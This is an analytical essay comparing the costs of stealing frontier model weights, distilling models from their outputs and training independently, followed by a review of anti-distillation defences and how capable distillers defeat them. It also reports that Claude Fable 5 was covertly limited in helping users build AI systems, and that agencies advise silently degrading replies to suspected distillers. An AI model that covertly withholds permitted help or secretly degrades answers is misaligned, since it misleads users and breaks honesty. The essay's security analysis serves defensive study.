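No company or government appears to have confirmed that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. The best-known losses were leaks by people who already had access. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, though Meta had given them only to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models.

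Hackers reached model weights in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) says that Fireworks discovered the misuse of internal credentials on 6 October and at first detected no access to customers' models or data sets. An updated notice on 9 November said that the intruders had reached some customers' data sets and incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes the weights as partially created models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that wanted money. Nothing suggests that the files included a frontier model.

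The Fireworks case is a reason to be careful with the clean record. The company took a month to report that intruders had reached model weights, and a more skilled attacker might leave fewer traces. A lab that discovered a theft might keep it quiet, and a state that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to do the same.

Officials and reporters doubt that the labs could stop a capable state. In April, senators wrote to nine AI companies asking whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). On 4 December, Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported that reviews had found the labs' protection insufficient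 against sophisticated attacks. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, though Reuters couldn't verify this. Protection against leading state-backed groups is meant to start at the next level, SL4. If the report is right, the labs' defences do little to explain why no theft has been confirmed.

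### What each channel supplies

| What a rival wants | Channel | How large the difference is |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model, ready to use | Weights | Good students keep up to about nine tenths of the score on some tests, and much less on factual knowledge |
| Abilities behind the provider's filters | Weights; outputs in part | Students recovered about 40 percent of one gap in chemistry |
| A strong starting point for further training | Weights | A distiller has to pre-train or download its own |
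| Full probabilities, activations and hidden reasoning | Weights | Far more information per token, with an unknown effect on a frontier student |
| General reasoning and programming ability | Both | Smallest where the distiller's own model is already strong |
| Freedom from monitoring and cut-off | Both | A distiller has it only after training, and only for the student |
| A model without refusals | Both | The thief's is stronger |
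| Access to each new model on its release day | Outputs | A thief has to break in again |
| The training recipe | Neither | Either kind of rival has to steal it separately or work it out |

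## What distillation, theft and independent training cost a rival

Even the largest known campaign of queries to distill a model probably cost less than $20 million. A state with experienced hackers could attempt to steal the weights for a similar sum, and stolen weights give a rival more than a distilled model does. Training a leading model independently costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run and billions once experiments are included.

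### The teacher's answers

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Lambert assumed in Interconnects that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies his assumption to Anthropic's other counts and adds two known training sets. It prices every token at 25 dollars per million, roughly what Anthropic charged in early 2026 for text generated by its largest Claude model.

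| Data | Tokens (billions) | Cost at 25 dollars per million tokens (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5–3.75 | 40,000–90,000 |
| R1's samples for its student models | 4 | 100,000 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 | 500,000 |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges | 150–400 | 3.75–10 million |
| Alibaba's exchanges | 290–720 | 7.2–18 million |

The companies probably paid less than this. A coding agent resends its files and earlier steps with each request, and providers charge less for input than for output. If four fifths of the tokens were input at 5 dollars per million, the average price would be 9 dollars per million, and the Moonshot and MiniMax traffic would cost 1.35 to 3.6 million dollars. Providers also discount repeated input.

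Flat-rate subscriptions could reduce the cost further. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported averaged about 690 exchanges each, which would cost 170 to 430 dollars at the price above. If every account were a 20-dollar subscription that lasted a month, the three campaigns would have cost 480,000 dollars, or 4.8 million with 200-dollar subscriptions. Lambert notes that Anthropic didn't say whether the queries came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code, so nobody outside the companies can tell which price applies. Resellers' fees are also unknown.

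A distiller also pays for answers it throws away. At full price, a lab that kept one answer in five after checking them would pay 2.5 million dollars for a training set the size of Olmo 3's. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost 3 to 8 million dollars at full price, equal to 2 to 6 percent of the 141 million dollars it spent on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025.

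### What a distiller still has to pay for

The student's base model costs nothing if the lab downloads an open-weight one. The fine-tuning that follows is cheap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, convert a training run into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

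These estimates assume that Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations a second, a utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) of 0.15 to 0.35 and a price of 1.50 to 3.00 dollars an hour. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's largest Qwen student has 32 billion parameters, so three passes through 4 billion tokens would take $2.3\times10^{21}$ operations and cost 3,000 to 13,000 dollars. A student that uses 100 billion parameters per token and makes two passes through 200 billion tokens (invented figures) would cost 0.3 to 1.3 million dollars.

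Reinforcement learning costs more. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, the student makes 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, and every 12 chips generate 5,000 tokens a second. The attempts would then take a million chip-hours, or 1.5 to 3 million dollars. Since they take most of the computing, the whole run would cost less than twice that. The lab also needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and none of these writers estimates what those tasks would cost.

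A rival that distills a model may spend as much on staff as on the model's answers. Lambert calls working out how to use the answers without making the student model worse "fundamentally a research problem". Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at DeepSeek at 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year. A team of 50 paid 150,000 dollars each would cost 7.5 million dollars a year.

A single distilled model, built on someone else's base model, might therefore cost between $5 million and $30 million if the lab already knows what to do. Finding out takes experiments, which are usually the largest expense.

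### What a theft costs

RAND defines the five classes of attacker behind SL1 to SL5 by staff, time and money.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to (dollars) | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | 1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | 10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | 1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies |
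| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical break-ins | A year | 10 million | Leading state-backed group |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | 1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

RAND also puts insiders in OC3. They have much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, but they already have access.

These budgets define the classes and don't estimate the cost of stealing a particular model. They also leave out most of what makes an attacker capable. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is 100,000 dollars each, which covers little beyond salaries. The OC4 group already has its tools, its infrastructure and the state's legal protection. RAND pointed out in 2024 that an operation costs much less than building the capability did, because the group can reuse its tools. If a method of breaking into the Chrome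 browser costs 500,000 dollars to buy or develop, an agency that uses it in ten operations spends 50,000 dollars on it per operation.

Building the capability for cyber operations is expensive. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on them, and reports that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for its own in 2020. A company without government backing can't buy that capability for $10 million, though it might bribe an employee.

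If OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is at or just below SL3, as reported, an OC4 operation would have a fair chance of reaching the weights for about what Moonshot's and MiniMax's answers would cost at full price. If one in ten such operations succeeded, a stolen model would cost 100 million dollars on average. Leading cyber powers could keep trying, since RAND says each can run more than 100 such operations a year.

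The thief then has to run the model. At Denain and Wu's hourly prices, running a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would cost 160,000 to 320,000 dollars a year on the 12 chips that could hold it at 4 bits per weight, or 0.6 to 1.2 million on the 45 chips needed at 16 bits. Serving 100 million people with 18,500 chips would cost 240 to 490 million dollars a year. For comparison, Anthropic spent 2.38 billion dollars on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

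### What independent training costs

A published training cost usually covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that, a lab pays for small-scale experiments, synthetic data, and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how three companies' spending was split between final runs and this other work. They took total spending for MiniMax and Z.AI from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents, and for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports. For the final runs, they converted the computing used to train each released model into dollars.

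| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| Z.AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |

A lab that learns what works from the leaders should be able to skip some experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction, and Denain and Wu consider that consistent with its large distillation campaign. But much of its total depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between 5 and 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, though this is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.AI's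 share is close to OpenAI's, even though the American agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Distillation evidently didn't remove the need for experiments at either Chinese company.

Spending on frontier models has grown since 2024. Epoch AI, citing reports in The Information, puts the cost of training Anthropic's models in 2025 at 4.1 billion dollars. After Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 26 October 2026, Tom's Hardware estimated that the company had spent at least 5.93 billion in the first half of the year on training, research and internal use, which includes running Claude for its own staff. Nobody has published how much of that went to final training runs. If their share were between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, they would have cost 0.6 to 1.3 billion. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending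 about 50 billion dollars on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

A rival that can wait pays much less. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, and at constant computing prices, a lab that knew the better methods could match the results of OpenAI's $480 million of final runs for about $170 million after one year and $60 million after two. Epoch AI estimates that R1, released only months after o1, took about a tenth of the computing it guesses OpenAI used for o1. Distillation therefore saves a lab the most when it wants an ability that is still new.

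### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

The best-known low figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. The result covers only V3's final training run, though people often quote it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek said at the time that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries.

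The figure is plausible for a final run. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4\times10^{24}$ operations, including V3's training. By Denain and Wu's formula, that would cost 3 to 15 million dollars, assuming the chip's higher speed for the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek chose. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of its budget as those of the three companies above, a 5.6-million-dollar run would imply 25 to 58 million dollars of computing for research and development.

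The NSA, CISA and FBI call the 5.6 million dollar figure "misleading" for a different reason. They say it omits the "true cost" of data DeepSeek got by distilling American models. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omitted amount is probably small. At 25 dollars per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to collect 224 billion tokens to spend as much as the final run cost. Anthropic's count suggests it collected fewer than 4 billion from Claude, though it may have taken far more from other companies.

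If the agencies mean what the same data would have cost without an American model to query, the omission could be very large, because someone had to pay for that model. But DeepSeek didn't pay for it, and a later distiller wouldn't either. The agencies' complaint is a fair warning that a lab without access to stronger models might not get the same result for the same money, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek misstated its own spending. The cost of the experiments is probably a bigger omission than the price of the answers.

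### Comparing the three routes

| Route | Item | Cost (dollars) | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Moonshot's and MiniMax's answers | 3.75–10 million, probably less | Rough: Lambert guessed the length of the exchanges, and the price is a list price |
| Distillation | Fine-tuning the student | 3,000 to 1.3 million | Fair for DeepSeek's student; the larger student is invented |
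| Distillation | Reinforcement learning | 1.5–6 million | Weak: invented attempts and chip speed |
| Distillation | A year of research computing at an accused lab | 141–216 million | Good: company filings, though Z.AI's omits hardware it owns |
| Theft | One operation by a leading state-backed group | Up to 10 million | Definition of a class, with no allowance for failure |
| Theft | One top-priority state operation | Up to 1 billion | Definition of a class |
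| Theft | Running one copy for a year | 0.16–1.2 million | Fair: the size of the model is an assumption |
| Theft | Serving 100 million people for a year | 240–490 million | Weak: invented chip speed |
| Independent training | DeepSeek V3, final run | 5.6 million | Good for what it covers: the company's own count at an assumed price |
| Independent training | OpenAI's final runs in 2024 | 480 million | Fair: Epoch AI's estimate |
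| Independent training | Anthropic's research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least 5.93 billion | Good: estimate from a regulatory filing |

The routes also take different amounts of time. Alibaba's campaign lasted 45 days, and a lab then needs weeks or months to filter the answers and train on them. RAND assumes an OC4 group has a year to steal the weights, though the group could plan the theft before the model exists. Epoch AI puts a final training run at three months, but an independent lab also needs months or years of experiments before it.

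A distiller currently runs little legal risk. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the companies behind these campaigns as facing "near-zero expected cost". When Anthropic bans their accounts, new ones replace them within hours. American courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, and an indictment of someone in China would be hard to enforce. The article argues for sanctions, so its author has a reason to stress how little has happened so far, but no later source reports that a distiller has faced a serious penalty.

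That could change. Just Security calls for the US government to put the companies on its Entity List, which would cut off their legal supply of American chips, and to block them from the financial system if they continue. For a lab that needs those chips, this would cost far more than buying the answers. Listing might not be ruinous, though. The government listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025, and the company still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026.

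### The choice for a rival short of chips

At 1.50 to 3.00 dollars per chip-hour, MiniMax's research budget would keep 5,000 to 11,000 chips running all year. Anthropic's research budget for the first half of 2026 would have kept 450,000 to 900,000 running for six months, if it had rented the same chips at the same price. A rival with 10,000 chips can't follow Anthropic's route, however much money it has, unless it buys, rents or smuggles more. According to Just Security, a US official told reporters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. But Lambert thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips.

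Lambert also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a lab with more money than chips can have the provider's chips write its training data. The computing gained this way seems small. At 5,000 tokens a second for every 12 chips, writing 400 billion tokens takes about 270,000 chip-hours, the work of 30 chips for a year. MiniMax's research budget would buy 47 to 94 million chip-hours. Even if a frontier model ran ten times more slowly, writing those tokens would take only a few percent of that. A distiller gains mainly from the quality of the answers, which its own chips couldn't produce without a model as good as the teacher.

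An intelligence service with a hundred chips and experienced hackers would probably choose theft. A company that wants to sell its own model is more likely to distill, because it already has researchers and a base model, and it would struggle to serve stolen weights to many customers or sell them openly. A government that controls both kinds of organisation can do both at once.

### Whether cheap distillation makes theft less attractive

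Distillation could reduce a rival's incentive to steal. None of the writers discussed here has made this argument in print, but it follows from the earlier formula for what theft adds, $(1-f)V$. Let $p$ be the chance that a theft succeeds, $C$ the cost of the operation, and $L$ the expected loss from penalties if someone discovers it. For a rival that can distill, theft pays only if

$$p\,(1-f)\,V>C+L$$

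Suppose that the weights are worth a billion dollars to a company, that a theft has a 30 percent chance of success, and that $C$ is 10 million and $L$ 50 million (all invented numbers). Without distillation, the company would expect to gain 300 million from a theft that costs it 60 million. If distillation gave it 90 percent of the value, the expected gain from theft would fall to 30 million, which is less than the cost. At 40 percent, the gain would be 180 million and theft would still be profitable. The break-even point is $f=0.8$.

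For an intelligence service, $L$ is close to zero, so with the other numbers unchanged, theft is the better choice unless distillation delivers about 97 percent of the value. For many of the service's purposes, $f$ is also lower, because distillation is worst at passing on the abilities that providers filter out. Cheap distillation might therefore deter a company from stealing, but it would do little to deter the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

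Openly published weights can reduce the incentive to steal a model, even for groups that don't distill. When Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, any government or criminal group can download a model a few months behind the best, so stealing a better one is worth less to them. But a lab that distills well may value stolen weights more, because it has the staff to use the stolen model as a teacher.

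By the same formula, blocking distillation can make stealing the weights more attractive. If an owner's defences made its model's answers less useful to rivals, cutting $f$ from 0.9 to 0.4, the company in the example would go from having no reason to steal the weights to having a strong one. An owner whose defences work should therefore expect more attempts at theft.

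## Making outputs harder to learn from and easier to trace

Nobody appears to have shown that any defence greatly reduces what a well-funded distiller gets from a model's answers. A model's owner can withhold part of each answer, alter the wording, mark the text so that a student model trained on it can be traced, or look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Most of these measures also make the service worse for some honest customers.

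### Withholding the reasoning

A student model usually learns more from worked steps than from answers alone, so hiding the reasoning trace is an obvious defence. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that OpenAI returns only summaries of the reasoning for its o-series models and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared withholding with other ways of changing a reply, in nine versions altogether. The teacher and the student were two of Alibaba's open-weight models, with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied each defence to these replies and trained a new student on the result. Jiang also applied the defences to the teacher's own test answers, to measure what a customer would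 lose. Two ratios sum up the results:

$$\text{DE}=\frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}},\qquad \text{DC}=1-\frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A good defence has a low DE, meaning the student learns little, and a low DC, meaning customers lose little. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defence. The mathematics test was MATH-500 and the programming test was HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. Most of the teacher's scores under defence can be calculated from the DC values Jiang reports.

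| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, coding (%) | Teacher, maths (%) | Teacher, coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Another model paraphrases every reply | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 30 percent of replies deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |

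Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. The other differences between students are about as large as chance would produce on tests of this size. For example, the gap between 91.5 and 93.9 percent in coding is four problems. Paraphrasing had no clear effect on the student but broke some of the teacher's code, so it left the provider worse off. Jiang concludes that rewriting an answer while keeping it correct and complete also preserves what a student can learn from it.

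The drop in the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent is odd, because Jiang stripped the reasoning from finished replies, and a correct final answer should still be correct without the working above it. The stripping probably removed or damaged many final answers too. If so, the student trained on many broken answers, and the experiment exaggerates both the protection from stripping and the loss of accuracy. A commercial provider that hides its model's reasoning still lets the model reason and then returns a complete answer, so its customers mainly lose the chance to check the working.

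The defence may have had little effect on coding because, as Jiang suggests, a program already contains its own reasoning. But the student was a capable model to begin with, so it may also have had little left to learn. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that models from the same family often gained nothing from distillation. A DE close to 1 can mean either that the defence failed or that the student had little to gain from distillation.

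Summaries of a model's reasoning are a compromise between customers who want to see the reasoning and an owner who wants to hide it, but other models can still learn from them. In *The Distillation Game*, a small student model learned about as much from commercial models' summaries as from an open model's full traces. Hiding the trace isn't fully safe either, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that distillers try to get models to reveal it.

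### Changing which words the model picks

A provider can also interfere with the sampling itself. Savani and colleagues proposed the best-known method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), in 2025. It raises the probability of tokens that would do the most harm to a student trained on them:

$$\tilde q_k\propto\exp\left(\frac{z_k}{T}+\lambda\,h_k\right)$$

Here $z_k$ is the teacher's logit for token $k$, $T$ is the temperature, $h_k$ is the estimated harm, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda=0$ the model samples normally. The owner doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it estimates the harm on a small stand-in:

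$$h_k=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(k)$$

The first factor is the direction of change in the stand-in's weights $\theta$ that would most increase its errors on some useful task. The second is the direction in which training on token $k$ would push those weights. When the two point the same way, training on the token would increase the stand-in's errors, so ADS makes that token more likely.

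In the earlier example, the teacher gave Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05. If the estimated harm is −1 for the right answer and +1 for each wrong one, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the probabilities become 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. Distillers and ordinary customers both get more wrong answers. The method would not make answers worse for customers if the harmful tokens were always other ways to phrase the same thing, but some of them are mistakes.

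Libon and colleagues report that ADS reduced a student's accuracy by about 40 percent when the teacher lost about 20 percent of its own. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a seven-billion-parameter teacher. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy, so the milder settings matter more.

The American agencies' September advisory recommends a different approach to noise, called differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to a model's outputs so that they reveal less about the model. According to Help Net Security, the agencies acknowledge that this reduces accuracy and suggest combining it with rate limits and monitoring. Jiang thinks a formal guarantee would require too much noise to be practical for text.

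Providers have also altered what goes into the model. Libon and colleagues recount that source code leaked from Anthropic's Claude Code showed the company's servers could silently add descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. No published test shows how well this works.

### Tests against a more capable distiller

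Most tests of these defences assume a distiller who asks each question once, keeps every reply and trains on all of them equally. Real distillers choose their data, so Allouah and colleagues tested the defences against a student model that gives more weight to the replies that help it most. This reweighting used no extra queries and changed none of the text.

They also proposed a cheaper defence, which they call Product-of-Experts. At each step it blends the teacher's probabilities $q_k$ with those of a small stand-in student, $s_k$:

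$$\tilde q_k\propto q_k^{\,1-\gamma}\,s_k^{\,\gamma}$$

The blend makes a token less likely wherever the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the small model does, because those are the tokens a student could learn from. It needs no gradients, so it runs faster than ADS. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher's score (%) | Student that treats all replies equally (%) | Student that favours useful replies (%) | Time to write a reply |
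|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | about 57 | 56.7 | 1× |
| ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |

ADS lowers the careless student's accuracy by 23 percentage points and the teacher's by five. The selective student loses only about five points, roughly as much as the teacher. Customers would see the teacher's error rate rise from 12.8 to 17.9 percent, or 40 percent more mistakes, and the provider would need almost three times as much computing time to write each reply. On the harder problems in MATH, the selective student again did better than the careless one, but by a smaller margin.

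Allouah and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check the teacher's reasoning. ADS scored worse than Product-of-Experts, whose traces stayed much closer to those of the undefended teacher. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces mostly agreed with Claude. Neither defence was best on every measure. Allouah and colleagues regard the leakage they measured as a minimum, since a distiller with more resources could do everything their student did and more.

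Libon and colleagues explain why such tests disagree. A claim that a defence works means little, they argue, unless it states three things about the distiller:

1. The query budget $Q$, which is the total number of requests the distiller can make.
2. The data budget $D$, which is the number of different prompts it has.
3. The interface $P$, which covers what a customer may send, what the provider does to the reply before returning it, and what comes back with the text.

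Earlier tests usually set the query budget $Q$ equal to the prompt budget $D$ and assumed a bare interface. The budgets are separate because good prompts are expensive to write, while an extra query costs only the provider's fee. Interfaces can also change between models, as when OpenAI and Google restricted log-probabilities.

They retested ADS with the original models and the same 5,231 GSM8K prompts, changing one thing at a time. With the original budgets and interface, ordinary cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When they doubled the query budget, the defence had almost no effect at the three mildest of five settings. They then added one interface option, which some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its recent models. With this option and enough queries, the student recovered nearly all of its accuracy at all five settings.

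They suggest basing the distiller's query budget on what an honest customer needs. A defence that makes answers worse gives customers and distillers alike a reason to ask again. If it lowers a model's accuracy to 70 percent, and each try is independent, a customer needs about 1.4 queries per question on average to get a right answer. A test should allow the distiller at least as many. With that budget, the student model recovered almost completely, even at the defence's stronger settings.

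This evidence comes from testing one defence on small models and school arithmetic, and it may not carry over to a frontier model's work as a programming agent. But the economics would favour the distiller there too. If Moonshot and MiniMax paid at most 10 million dollars for their answers from Claude, a defence that doubled the number of queries they needed would cost them at most another 10 million, compared with the roughly 480 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against a weak distiller may be worse than none, because a company or a regulator would rely on it.

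### Tracing text into a student model

A watermark may let a model's owner prove that someone distilled the model, though it doesn't stop the distiller from learning. In a common design, the server uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, called green and red, and adds a small amount to the logit of every green token. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but the owner can use the key to count the green tokens.

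Text without the watermark should be about half green. If $G$ of $n$ tokens are green, the evidence for a watermark is

$$Z=\frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose 60 percent of the teacher's tokens are green. A 400-token reply would then contain 240 green tokens, compared with about 200 expected by chance, so $Z$ is 4. About one in 32,000 unmarked replies would score that high.

The watermark may survive distillation because supervised fine-tuning trains a student to predict the teacher's tokens, which are green slightly more often than chance. The student's excess of green tokens is probably smaller. If 51 percent of its tokens were green, the teacher's owner would need 40,000 tokens from the student to reach the same $Z$. If only a tenth of the student's training replies came from the watermarked teacher, the excess might shrink to 0.1 percentage points, and the owner would need 4 million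 tokens. Collecting that many is still easy if the student is an open-weight model, because the owner can run it. Reinforcement learning after distillation could weaken the watermark further.

A positive result is weaker evidence when the owner has run many tests. An owner that checked 1,000 models for one watermark at $Z=4$ would have about a 3 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If it checked them for 100 different watermarks, one for each version of its own models, it should expect about three false alarms, so the threshold has to rise with the number of tests. The formula also treats every token as a separate piece of evidence. A model that repeats a phrase also repeats its green tokens, which inflates $Z$ unless the owner counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once.

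The third limit is that a watermark, even with perfect statistics, shows only that the teacher's text reached the student. People post chatbots' answers on the web, and some of the student models of 2023 learned from such posts. A lab that trained on public web pages could inherit a watermark without querying the model. The owner needs other evidence, such as account records, to show who collected the text.

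A watermark does little harm to honest customers because it chooses among words to which the model already gave a high probability. It affects the output least where only one token will do, as in much computer code. Jiang therefore recommends watermarks over changes to the reply, though *DistillGuard* didn't test any watermarks. They would mainly raise the penalties a distiller can expect, which Just Security puts near zero today.

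An owner who never watermarked its text can still compare a suspect model with its own. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues assume the investigator has the student's weights and can query several possible teachers, but doesn't know the training data or method. Their procedure sends the same inputs to all the models, scores how closely the student matches each candidate and picks the closest. It covers image classifiers and image generators, and may not work as well on language models.

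The main measure is how often the procedure names the right teacher, and it covers only students that have one. High accuracy on this measure would therefore be little evidence that the procedure is safe for innocent labs. A procedure that always picks the closest candidate will pick one even for a model that learned from none of them, unless the investigator also requires a minimum similarity. False matches are harder to avoid with language models because labs train on much of the same public text, which makes their models similar even without distillation. Kimi K3's habit of calling itself Claude is similar but stronger evidence of distillation, because few other causes would make it do so that often.

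### Finding the accounts

Providers can also look for the collection itself. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies list several warning signs:

- use around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- unusual ratios of subscription use to API use
- accounts that behave in step with one another
- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user

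Anthropic relied on similar signals, and Fox News reports that the accused labs' traffic differed sharply from normal use.

Most of these signs also fit honest customers. A company running an automated service uses the model all night, and a developer with a new subscription may use it to the limit. The content of the queries isn't conclusive either. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillers who ask a model to work through hard science problems, criticise a piece of reasoning or explain how it graded an answer, and notes that people make the same requests for benign reasons. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that academics commonly distill commercial models for research, and that the field largely accepts this as long as they aren't building a competitor.

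Links between accounts are better evidence, as in Alibaba's case, so the agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share internet addresses, timing patterns and query volumes. SecureWorld notes that nobody has said who would run such an exchange between competitors or what legal protection they would have.

Distillers are also rare among customers, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people. If a share $\pi$ of accounts belongs to distillers, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those accounts and a share $\phi$ of the honest ones, then the chance that a flagged account is guilty is

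$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)\phi}$$

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them, close to the number Anthropic reported for Alibaba, belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distiller accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 22,500 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. For honest accounts to make up no more than a tenth of those flagged, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 4,000. The total and the error rates in this example are invented, and no provider appears to have published its real rates.

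### Changing replies without telling the user

How a provider treats a flagged account matters as much as how often it flags accounts wrongly. The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, according to CISA's announcement, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Providers could reduce the depth of the reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes, vary the style, or send the suspect's requests to a weaker model. The agencies recommend doing this without notice, because a distiller who knew could work around it, as SecureWorld explains. However, they say providers should inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators.

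Varying an answer's style or the route to it keeps the answer correct, so it does little harm to honest users, but Jiang's results suggest that it does little harm to a student model either. Giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning or a weaker model would do more to hinder distillation, but it would also hurt customers who were wrongly suspected. They might rely on a worse answer in a contract or an engineering design, and would have no reason to check it, complain or switch to another company.

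Evaluators send many difficult questions in a short time, which looks like distillation, and a provider can only inform the evaluators it knows about. A university group testing a model from an ordinary account might therefore publish scores for a model it wasn't using.

Anthropic had already tried silent changes for a different purpose in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and limited the model's help with building frontier AI systems, including the software that trains large models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison quotes a passage from the model's safety documentation, according to which users would not see these limits. According to the same passage, the safeguards against distillation would be visible, as would those for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The case is therefore evidence about how users react to silent changes, not about a silent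 defence against distillation.

Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but researchers accused it of "secret sabotage" within hours, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the secrecy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Critics who study open models had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Goldman notes that some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

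Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and API refusals would include a reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, had already called the model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

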